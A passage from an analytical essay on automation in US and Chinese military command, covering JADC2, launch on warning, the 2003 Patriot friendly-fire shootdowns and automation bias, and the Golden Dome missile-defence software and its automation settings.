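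### How far the Pentagon has got

By April 2025 the Pentagon had made much less progress than the strategy implied. GAO's auditors spent more than two years on their review and interviewed officials from all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. They found that the services were still pursuing their own projects largely in isolation. Officials at several commands could not explain how their work contributed to the common plan.

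The original aim was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely viewed this idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. Officials at the Pentagon's AI office said the department would not have a single data repository or integration layer.

Some obstacles were technical, such as contractors' proprietary interfaces. Others came from rules and habits. Data about the location of forces is usually highly classified, and a service that can classify its own data may not have the authority to move it to a network with a different classification. Intelligence agencies also have their own data standards and often do not share data with the wider military.

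The US military did better with narrower tasks. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, told GAO that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets a day after adopting tools from a series of Pentagon experiments. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day in one operation, and its officials believed that advanced AI could raise that to 5,000. At 5,000 a day, one person approving every target around the clock would have about 17 seconds for each.

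These tools were moving from sharing data to sharing advice. Under a requirements document from October 2024, JADC2 systems should generate possible courses of action and select the best.

GAO's report describes nuclear command, a large system that connects the president with the military, as a separate effort and does not assess it. The report's findings show how hard it is to connect military systems in general, but they are only indirect evidence about the nuclear links.

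Later audits have the same gap. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025) examined information sharing with allies. In August 2026 GAO recommended that the Army prepare a detailed schedule and a full cost estimate for its new command network. GAO still listed all three of its 2025 recommendations as open in July 2026. The Pentagon had meanwhile chosen the Maven Smart System as the core of its plan to connect the services, so a common layer for conventional forces may be closer than its officials had told the auditors.

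Congress created a separate budget programme for nuclear command in the defence act for 2024 and required a yearly assessment, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Congressional Budget Office expects modernising and maintaining nuclear command to cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. The separate budget lets nuclear command modernise without waiting for JADC2, though it will still share satellites with conventional forces.

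In *Back to the Future*, however, Wirtz and Larsen (2026) describe a revival among American military strategists of "conventional-nuclear integration", which combines both kinds of force in a single strategy for deterring Russia or China in a particular region. Supporters expect it to strengthen deterrence and reassure allies, while critics worry about entanglement. A staff that plans both kinds of operation together would have good reason to want software that covers both. The software would advise on both, but different people could still release each kind of weapon.

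### Klare's building blocks

Michael Klare argued in 2020 that JADC2 would supply the building blocks of an automated nuclear command system. He expected it to first merge data and later acquire programs that narrow a commander's options. Because the Pentagon intended to integrate JADC2 with nuclear command, he expected these programs to become a model for the nuclear system or a part of it. Reports from a conventional war would then automatically feed into the nuclear system's threat assessment and might raise the alert level.

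Klare saw other countries moving in the same direction. Russia opened a National Defence Control Centre in Moscow in 2014 to assess threats and direct the response, nuclear or otherwise. Klare warned of a "flash war", in which each side's software would mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack and respond with precautions of its own. He compared this to a "flash crash", in which trading programs react to one another and share prices collapse.

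The first half of this forecast has held up well. The Pentagon started with data, then moved to programs that help choose targets, and the officers in charge of nuclear forces openly want software that prepares options for a president. Six years later, little public evidence supports the second half. No published audit or official statement describes conventional targeting software that automatically feeds nuclear warning systems, and the Pentagon has struggled to connect even its conventional systems.

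Klare may still turn out to be right. Money and better AI could remove many of the obstacles that GAO described, and a classified link could already exist.

Software that gives advice would not gain the ability to launch a missile just by receiving more data, even over a longer period. Nuclear crews check each order against sealed codes, and two people must act on it together. To give a program control, a government would have to give it valid codes and remove the crews' part in the launch, and merging data requires neither step.

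Klare also makes a more modest claim, that people would keep the final say but have very little left to decide. This is much more convincing, because shared data and advice would be enough to bring it about.

### One command for drones

The clearest current move towards unification is Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent obtained a memo dated 30 November 2026 that sets the command's start date as 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission is to work with the services and industry to "rapidly build and sustain" large numbers of affordable unmanned systems, with no mention of nuclear forces.

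The new four-star command for autonomous warfare looks more like a supplier than a battlefield controller. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities" and wants decisions and money to move closer to front-line units, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). A single headquarters could still push the services towards common control software, which could lead to shared execution for drones.

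A new command of this type needs a law, which Congress may not pass. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support for the command as doubtful. According to the memo, the defence secretary can instead delegate the powers he already has.

### China's single missile force

China has joined nuclear and conventional weapons by having one branch of its military, the Rocket Force, operate both kinds of land-based missile. In the United States, the Air Force operates the nuclear missiles in silos, and the Army operates most of the conventional ground-launched ones.

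China's DF-26, an intermediate-range missile, can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, so a unit that trains to attack an airbase with conventional warheads may also have a nuclear mission. Gebara told Congress that the DF-26 is precise enough to suit a low-yield nuclear warhead, and that China is probably seeking warheads of less than 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb.

In a war, an American commander might try to destroy DF-26 launchers that were threatening US ships and hit nuclear-armed ones by mistake. China's leaders could take this for an attempt to disarm them. US sensors could also detect the launch of a DF-26 but not identify its warhead, so the United States could misjudge whether it was nuclear. Both mistakes are possible even if nuclear and conventional command share no software.

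Launch authority in China is much more centralised than the missile force. Peter Singer notes that it belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission. A unit with both nuclear and conventional warheads therefore has no right to choose between them. Officers below the chairman can probably approve some conventional launches, and nuclear orders probably follow a separate procedure, but this is an inference because China does not publish its rules.

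### Launch on warning

Gebara put China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, on course to exceed 1,000 by 2030. He also described a shift towards launch on warning, which China calls "early-warning counterstrike". Under this policy, China would fire after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads landed. If the warning were false, the launch would break China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

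China has probably loaded more than 100 solid-fuel missiles into three new fields of silos. An enemy can find and target silos in advance, so the missiles are safest if China launches them before an attack arrives. China can launch solid-fuel missiles this quickly because crews do not have to fuel them first.

Western analysts long believed that China stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. A missile that must launch within minutes needs its warhead fitted in advance. If China has extended the practice of keeping warheads on missiles to its new silos, it has given up a physical safeguard like the one that Pavel Podvig thinks still protects the interceptors around Moscow.

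Launch on warning also requires several steps to happen quickly. Satellites or radars must detect the attack, officers must confirm it, the chairman must decide, and the order must reach the missile crews. China has infrared satellites and large ground radars, and Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping it to build a missile-warning system. Outsiders know little about how these parts work together. China has not said whether two kinds of sensor must detect an attack before officers treat a warning as real, or how much of the assessment is automatic.

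The short time available suggests that China will automate detection and communication as far as it can. This is an inference from its posture, and no source inside the Chinese system confirms it. The chairman's decision may then become the slowest step. China could use software to speed up the steps before and after his decision, delegate his authority to other people, or set conditions for an automatic launch. No public evidence shows that it has delegated his authority or set such conditions.

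### AI in Chinese command

China's military wants AI for conventional command. The Pentagon's annual reports on China describe a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which networks and AI would find weak points in an enemy's forces and help several services strike them together. The concept closely resembles JADC2. Klare cites a study of Chinese military writing in which strategists expected AI to transform warfare and thought victory would require superiority in AI.

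None of this is direct evidence about nuclear command. The Chinese procurement requests that Singer cites did not concern nuclear decisions, which is slight evidence against AI being used in nuclear command.

China has little old equipment to replace, as Saltini and colleagues note, so it could move faster than the United States if it chose to. It could design common software for the Rocket Force's nuclear and conventional units from the start.

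### From shared data to shared execution

In the United States, nuclear and conventional forces have shared some sensors and links since the Cold War, but nuclear orders have kept their own codes and crews throughout. In conventional command, the Pentagon has moved from shared data to shared advice within a few years, and its plans for pre-approved authorities would take it further. The same engineering could join nuclear and conventional command if a government allowed it. The main barriers are politics and the military's fear of an unauthorised launch.

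China may be closer than the United States to joining nuclear and conventional command, but the evidence is much weaker. If one network carries orders to all the Rocket Force's units, China already has a shared system for carrying out nuclear and conventional missile orders, with authority to release nuclear weapons held in Beijing. No public source establishes that such a network exists. Even if it does, it would not join nuclear launch to air defence, because the air force runs most of China's long-range air-defence missiles.

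## Patriot friendly fire in Iraq in 2003

Air defence is also the mission in which armed forces have been most willing to let machines fire on their own. The US Army's Patriot missile system could do this during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and its crews had standing permission to shoot in self-defence. In eleven days, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American fighter attacked a Patriot battery.

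### Two modes and a two-person crew

A Patriot battery typically includes a radar, several launchers and a control station, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. Two soldiers in the station watch the radar tracks, and a battalion command centre coordinates several batteries. The system needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

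A contractor's engineer told John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a short-lived system that defended missile silos in North Dakota. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that Safeguard's designers expected a nuclear war at the edge of space, whereas Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the radar picture is cluttered and mistakes are much more likely. The Army therefore told its first Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because people could not manage every step of intercepting Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles in time. In 1992 Hawley warned the Army, without success, against relying on the mode, because it was almost all-or-nothing and gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

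The Patriot's computer classifies an object mainly by its flight path, including its speed, altitude and angle of descent. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that sends an aircraft a coded signal and waits for a coded reply. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder cannot reply, so IFF alone cannot distinguish it from a missile.

The crew sees the computer's classification of an object as a symbol on a screen. They can repeat the IFF query and call up the object's flight data, which may show that a supposed missile is flying only as fast as an aircraft. They can see what other units' radars have detected only if the data link is working.

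### Eleven days, three incidents

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. They checked for an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply, received none and fired. The Patriot missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

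The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Tornado's descent had matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had also failed, probably because of a power loss that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could not try a second, unencrypted IFF mode because nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

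The inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The British inquiry's figure is probably more reliable, because the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. It is also unclear which mode the battery was in, because the inquiry describes a crew that chose to launch, while Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns.

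On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot thought the battery was the enemy's and fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claimed, without giving a source, that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system on automatic. That account may be garbled. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who was there, said people at the site mistook the F-16's missile for a mortar attack, according to a 2004 article preserved in the AI Incident Database.

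After the Tornado was lost, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but they could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. The order was meant to give people a second look at each target.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the battalion command centre also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery detected the track and concluded it was the target. The three reports made everyone "increasingly confident", according to the official summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two missiles were launched, killing White.

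According to the Post, the command centre ordered the launch. In Hawley's more troubling account, the officer in charge there said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. Because of a safeguard that was supposed to add a human decision, this order made the first available launcher fire.

It is also uncertain what the radars had detected. According to the official summary, operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley wrote in 2017 that interference had created a track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor's own seeker then found White's aircraft. Riggs reported in *Blue On Blue* (2004) that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so the question may never be settled.

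Riggs, who relied partly on unnamed Army sources, also described a near miss. The computer relabelled the F/A-18 flown by White's flight leader as a ballistic missile. Another battery, about 100 miles to the south, had orders to launch but had more time. Its officers studied the flight data and did not fire.

### Rare errors and many friendly aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Over 30 days, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, the board estimated that their radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

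Suppose, for illustration, there were four million such observations and the software mistook an aircraft for a missile once in a million. It would have reported four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so about three in ten of its missile warnings would have been wrong. A crew that knew only the one-in-a-million error rate would trust those warnings far too much.

The board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack much better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

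Operational tests had already shown the Army that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley found that the results never reached crew training. Riggs saw false missile tracks on screens in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, a contractor's employee burst into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly downed a Navy F/A-18. An Army report later said that a battery in Jordan had seen similar tracks before the war, but that nobody had told the units in Kuwait.

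### Automation bias

Hawley describes two effects of automation bias, the unwarranted reliance on a machine's output. People stop monitoring the machine properly, and they tend to follow its recommendations even when other evidence should make them hesitate.

Patriot crews learned this reliance in training. Hawley describes a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". Crews trained mostly on drills with a known correct response, so they got little practice at deciding whether the computer was wrong. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that crews with such limited training should not be given such a lethal system.

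In the Tornado case, the crew treated the missing IFF reply as confirmation of the computer's label, which is the clearest sign of automation bias there. The computer had already used the absence of a reply to classify the object, so checking it again added little. On 2 April, operators took agreement between several Patriot units as proof. Those units used similar radars and software, so they could easily have made the same mistake.

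Automation bias was only part of the cause. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed its rules of engagement, and US investigators found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The units near Karbala had received intelligence that Iraq might fire chemical weapons at them, so hesitation seemed dangerous. Hawley puts most of the blame on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

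Crews could also quickly lose trust in the Patriot system. The day after White's death, the screen of the battery that had shot him down showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. According to Riggs's sources, the battery had lost contact with its command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer believed the system and held back. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. If they had been missiles, the officers' distrust could have been disastrous.

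### What changed

The rules changed fastest. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this in effect took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get approval. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested. It was still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

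Britain decided to modify the Tornado so that the cockpit would warn of any IFF failure, and to have controllers check every aircraft's IFF after take-off. The US Army rewrote Patriot's software and tested a larger command post, after accepting that two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. But friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still common in the software's operational test in 2006. By 2017, instructors were teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley found, however, that training was not much longer than before and that similar errors still occurred in tests.

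Later losses also involved bad data, but there is less evidence that a machine decided to fire. On 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea for a Houthi anti-ship missile and shot it down. They narrowly missed a second F/A-18. The two crew members of the downed jet ejected safely. The ship's captain decided to fire, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, but the IFF and the data link had been failing, and the crew on watch did not know that the IFF was down. The Navy later found the IFF software problem across its fleet. On 1–2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es, and all six crew members survived. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* linked the losses to automation, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18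 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one piloted Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. US Central Command did not confirm that report, but if it is correct, the case is weak evidence about automated air defence.

### More data, less permission to fire

The Tornado's loss is an argument for sharing more data. MIT Technology Review reported that American radar planes were tracking friendly aircraft during the invasion, but Patriot batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes. The British inquiry thought that a crew with more information about the surrounding airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

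White's death supports stricter rules on permission to fire. The units were already sharing data, and their agreement made the mistake more convincing. More reports of the same kind would probably not have saved him, but a rule requiring someone to check the target's speed before any launch might have. The Defense Science Board recommended both better links between systems and more control for operators.

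Stricter rules on permission to fire have a drawback, because some targets arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, lists several short-range systems that can fire about six seconds after detecting a target. A person approving each shot that quickly can do little more than press the button.

One compromise would allow automatic fire only against ballistic missiles, which are the hardest for people to handle in time. That rule would not have protected White, because the computer had labelled his aircraft a ballistic missile. Permission to fire would have to depend on evidence from outside the battery, such as a satellite's detection of a launch, and the battery would need a reliable link to receive it. Tighter rules on automatic fire may therefore require more shared data, but neither remedy requires one program to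 control more kinds of weapon.

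## Golden Dome and automated missile defence

The Pentagon is nevertheless building Golden Dome, a planned shield over the United States against drones and ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. President Trump ordered it in January 2025 in *The Iron Dome for America*. It would at first rely mostly on existing radars, satellites and interceptors, and later add interceptors in orbit. The software that would connect them and direct many kinds of defensive weapon is the best current evidence that a military will put different weapons under one system, at least for defence.

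### The glue layer

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, calls this software a "glue layer" because it sits above the armed services' existing command systems and connects them. General Gregory Guillot heads Northern Command, which defends US territory. He told Congress that the challenge was to bring a dozen or more command systems onto one screen. Operators could then follow a missile from launch to final descent and call on any sensor or weapon.

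Nine companies are building the layer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome*. Six formed a group on their own, and the Pentagon later added Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. Each has its own contract, but they divide the work among themselves and brief Guetlein every week. They can vote to expel a company that falls behind, though Guetlein's chief engineer has the final say. They had given a live demonstration by March 2026, and Guetlein judged the software "comparable" to the older systems of the Army and the Missile Defense Agency.

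Guetlein described the layer's task in AFCEA's *Advancing the Golden Dome Shield*. The software must gather data from sensors across the country and work out what each object is, what it can do and where it is going. It then chooses the best weapon for each threat and passes that choice to the command system that fires and guides the interceptors. Finally, it must check whether the interception worked, so that another weapon can be used if it failed.

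Choosing which battery should engage each missile gets harder very quickly as a raid grows. If twenty missiles are approaching and any of five batteries could engage each one, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible assignments. Officers coordinating by telephone could easily send two interceptors after one missile and none after another.

Slides from an industry meeting in August 2025 gave the aim as "any sensor, any shooter", according to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025). A senior Air Force official had recently told government auditors that people now saw a very similar aim for the whole military as unrealistic. Golden Dome has a better chance of achieving this because it covers only defence and has one main customer, Northern Command. Guetlein also controls both the programme's contracts and its technical decisions.

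### From none to fully automated

In August 2026 Guetlein called for integrating Patriot, the ship-based Aegis system and THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at high altitude. "It all needs to be one system," he said, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026). He wants operators to choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated", and expects them to choose more as a battle speeds up.

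How unified Golden Dome would be therefore depends on its automation setting. Its sensors share data at every setting, and the software's choice of weapons is shared advice. The system would reach shared execution if people approved each interception, and shared release authority if it were "fully automated". Golden Dome could then have release authority over weapons on land, at sea and eventually in orbit, whereas Safeguard had it over only two types of interceptor guarding one missile field.

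Officials have not said publicly who may change the setting, or whether one setting would apply to every weapon. Daniel Karbler, a retired general who led the Army's missile-defence command, wants authority to fire pushed down "to the lowest level possible", because some targets appear without warning. In CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026), he cited a drone or balloon scare over El Paso, Texas, though he admitted he did not know the details. After the scare, the aviation authority announced a ten-day closure of the airspace.

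Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton told a 2025 conference that AI could move people from in the loop to on the loop and cut a crew of about a dozen to "two men in a can". The Army reached the opposite conclusion about Patriot's two-person crews after 2003. Better software may now make such small crews workable, but the risk of friendly fire gives the Army a reason to test the software before cutting crews.

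Golden Dome can be both "one system", as Guetlein remarked, and a "system of systems", as he calls it in his written testimony, *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein* (2026). The testimony says the components "can operate independently", so the Pentagon can replace one without rebuilding the rest. A Patriot battery, for example, would keep its own radar and could fight alone if the glue layer failed, but while the layer worked, it could direct the battery together with everything else.

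This design combines the two expected forms of military AI, many separate systems and a single system in charge. Its safety depends largely on whether each battery checks the layer's orders against its own radar or simply obeys them. Hackers will also target the layer. Guetlein said hackers began attacking US defence companies two days after his confirmation in July 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*.

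### Tests and money

Golden Dome's first major test took place in the autumn of 2025. Guetlein said only that it hit its target, according to Defense Daily's *Guetlein* (2026). The second test, in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, used lasers or similar weapons against drones and cruise missiles. Defense Secretary Hegseth said that a system called Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat had "autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" the threats. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, said the tests were meant to check the software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

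These accounts all come from people who run or promote the programme. They omit how many targets there were, whether friendly aircraft were nearby and what the operators did. "Autonomously" could mean that nobody was able to intervene, or that people were watching and ready to stop the system. NDTV Profit's *What Is Golden Dome?* (2026) adds that Hegseth has moved to limit the Pentagon's independent testing office.

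The Pentagon aims to have a first operational version by the summer of 2028 and the full shield in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). NDTV Profit cites reports that in its own plan the Pentagon expects only a demonstration under ideal conditions by the end of 2028. The next big test is due in 2027.

Golden Dome's funding is less certain than its schedule suggests. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion through a special budget bill and only $398 million through the regular one. Guetlein warned in August that without the special bill "there is no Golden Dome". In November his deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the temporary funding law then in force was not a concern because the programme was still spending the earlier money. That month, Senate appropriators proposed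 adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget.

Guetlein puts the total cost at $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a shield that does everything in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, including more than $700 billion for interceptors in orbit. Around the start of December 2026, the Pentagon cut SpaceX and two other companies from the group writing software to manage the armed satellites, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Пентагон виключив SpaceX із проєкту розробки супутників-перехоплювачів*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. SpaceX still works on the software that underlies the whole shield. This glue layer does not need weapons in orbit, so it could go ahead even if Congress refuses to pay for them.

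### The Guam prototype

The Pentagon is building a smaller system of this kind on Guam, a US island in the western Pacific that Chinese missiles can reach. Its defences combine 25 programmes and prototypes from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Missile Defense Agency. Lieutenant General Francisco Lozano told the Senate Armed Services Committee that a program called the Battle Manager would make them "behave as a unified system" (*To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026). He expected a first version of the island's defences in fiscal 2027.

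In August 2026 Lockheed Martin (2026) demonstrated its candidate for the Battle Manager at an Army laboratory in Texas that simulated conditions on Guam. The program merged data from Aegis and the Army's air-defence command system, examined hundreds of tracks and recommended a response to each threat. It is meant to replace operators' reliance on documents, voice calls, text messages and manual calculations.

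The prototype also took in air tasking orders, which tell aircraft what missions to fly, and airspace control orders, which set the rules for who may fly where. This connects air defence to aircraft control only through shared data, because the program reads the plans for friendly aircraft but does not direct them. Such plans might have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, though a damaged aircraft could return early or by another route and so not match its order.

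The prototype provides shared advice for the air-defence weapons themselves. The evidence for how well it works is weak, because it comes from a company competing for the contract and the demonstration took place in a laboratory.

### The argument from speed

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued for full automation in March 2026 while describing a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. According to Fine Day Radio, he imagined that the United States had 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile. He argued that a human operator might not be able to pick out the target by eye, and that an automatic response would carry little risk "because it's in space".

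A rough time budget shows how strong his argument is. The time left for people is the total minus what the machines and the interceptor need. The table compares Michael's scenario with the 30-minute flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile. Apart from the two totals, the numbers are invented.

| Step | Hypersonic missile, 90 seconds | Ballistic missile, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and track the missile | 20 seconds | 5 minutes |
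| Choose a weapon and send the order | 5 seconds | 1 minute |
| Interceptor's flight | 45 seconds | 10 minutes |
| **Left for people if the first shot hits** | 20 seconds | 14 minutes |
| Assess a miss and try again | 55 seconds | 12 minutes |
| **Left for people if a second shot is needed** | None | 2 minutes |

In the 90-second case, an operator who hesitates for more than 20 seconds loses the only shot. Against the ballistic missile, the operator has 14 minutes but must decide within two to leave time for a second shot. If a hundred warheads were arriving together, two minutes would allow about one second for each. Large raids therefore create pressure to automate even when the missiles take half an hour to arrive.

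Michael's 90 seconds must refer to a missile that defenders detect very late or can intercept only briefly, because a missile's whole flight would take longer. Grabien's *Gen. Guetlein* quotes the general describing hypersonic missiles that travel at 6,000 miles an hour and could attack the United States within an hour. Such a missile covers only 150 miles in 90 seconds. Golden Dome's new satellites should detect these missiles earlier, which would give people more time without changing who decides to fire.

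His claim about low risk is also too broad. The June test involved drones and cruise missiles, which share airspace with friendly aircraft. The Patriot batteries made their mistakes in 2003 in the same kind of airspace. Even in space, an automatic shot could be dangerous. An interceptor in orbit that attacks rockets just after launch would have only minutes to distinguish a nuclear missile from a rocket carrying a satellite. Destroying a Russian satellite launch by mistake could start a crisis. Michael's argument works best for warheads that sensors have tracked for some time and that are descending towards the United States.

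### Why retaliation can wait

An interceptor must reach a moving object before that object reaches its target, and a few seconds' delay can make this impossible. A retaliatory missile is usually aimed at a fixed target, such as a base or a command bunker, which will still be there an hour or a day later.

Leaders might still want to retaliate quickly if they feared that the attack would destroy their land-based missiles or kill the leaders themselves before they could give an order. A working shield would weaken both reasons to hurry. Trump's order says the United States will guarantee its ability to retaliate after an attack. *Statement by Honorable Marc J. Berkowitz* (2026), from the Pentagon's official for space policy, lists the retaliatory forces among the things that Golden Dome will protect.

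The first stage, due in 2028, will concentrate on attacks by smaller hostile states and on "decapitation", a surprise attack on national leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Fear of decapitation led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, and in 2019 it helped persuade Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin to propose an American equivalent. A defence that kept the president alive would make an automatic response less necessary, so automating the defence could help keep people in charge of retaliation.

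Guetlein says Golden Dome will "expand decision space". Karbler gives an example in which, during an invasion of Taiwan, China fires a single missile at the United States to test its resolve. If Golden Dome destroyed the missile, the president could take time to choose a response instead of deciding in the hours after the loss of a city.

### How a faster defence could hurry nuclear decisions

A missile shield that gives an American president more time to decide could also put pressure on other leaders to decide faster. Suppose Russia has 300 long-range missiles and the shield can stop 25. If Russia fires them all, 275 get through. But if an American first strike has already destroyed 270, Russia can fire only 30, and five get through. Russian leaders who feared such a strike would have a strong reason to launch early, on less evidence of an attack.

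AI could make this fear worse by helping the United States find mobile missiles and submarines. In a passage quoted in The New Republic, Jack Shanahan warns that constant AI tracking of nuclear forces could make a state doubt its ability to retaliate and so encourage it to strike first. Russia and China have said in a joint statement that Golden Dome ignores the link between offensive and defensive weapons.

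Supporters reply that Russia and China built new weapons anyway. Kari Bingen, a space-security specialist at CSIS, points out that the United States has kept its homeland defence at 44 ground-based interceptors while both countries developed new ways to reach American territory. Her colleague Tom Karako expects the finished shield to be much smaller than its critics fear. Melissa Dalton, a former Pentagon official, thinks it might even lead to talks with Russia and China.

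The danger depends mostly on the size of the system. The version planned for 2028 would hardly affect an attack by hundreds of Russian missiles, so Russia has little reason to launch early because of it. China has more reason to worry because it has fewer missiles. A large fleet of armed satellites, combined with AI that could find hidden launchers, would seriously threaten both countries' ability to retaliate. If they responded by preparing to launch sooner, an American president would have less time to decide what to do.

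### Who would use it

*Golden Dome Will Protect Homeland, Provide Layered Defense, Leaders Say* (Vergun, 2026) reports that Northern Command will operate the shield through a new headquarters, Joint Task Force Gold. Guillot, who leads Northern Command, also heads NORAD, so the same officer would oversee both the defence and the warning that goes to the president. Space Command helped write the requirements and would help connect the satellites to the weapons.

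Strategic Command, which plans nuclear strikes, has a liaison officer in Guetlein's office. Erwin (2026) reports in *Golden Dome to require unprecedented coordination between U.S. combatant commands* that it also sits with the other two commands on a council that supports Guetlein. Erwin also says Strategic Command has operational control of the ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California. This is hard to reconcile with Karbler's account, in which the Army's missile-defence staff has become the core of Northern Command's new task force. Even if Erwin is right, a headquarters that oversees both missions does not need one program that can fire both nuclear weapons and interceptors.

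The more important link is warning data. Golden Dome's satellites will detect launches around the world, and nuclear commanders will want to know about them too. General Stephen Whiting, the head of Space Command, wants the shield's command systems to "nest well" with those of other commands. Connecting these systems would be another case of entanglement. If NORAD relied on Golden Dome's combined picture, a single error could reach the interceptors and the president's emergency conference at the same time.

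Automatic firing could make a false alarm more convincing. Officers who learned that the system had launched forty interceptors might take this as confirmation of an attack, even though the software had acted on the same faulty data. No public document explains whether officers could still check the satellite and radar reports separately, as they did in 1979 and 1980.

### Left of launch

The Pentagon calls action against a missile before it flies "left of launch", because that period is left of the launch on a timeline. The methods include cyberattacks, sabotage, and air or missile strikes on launchers. The New Republic traces the term to a 2014 memo by the heads of the Army and Navy, who wanted cheaper ways to defend against missiles. A review from Trump's first term treated attacks on launchers as part of missile defence. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group,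 objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability.

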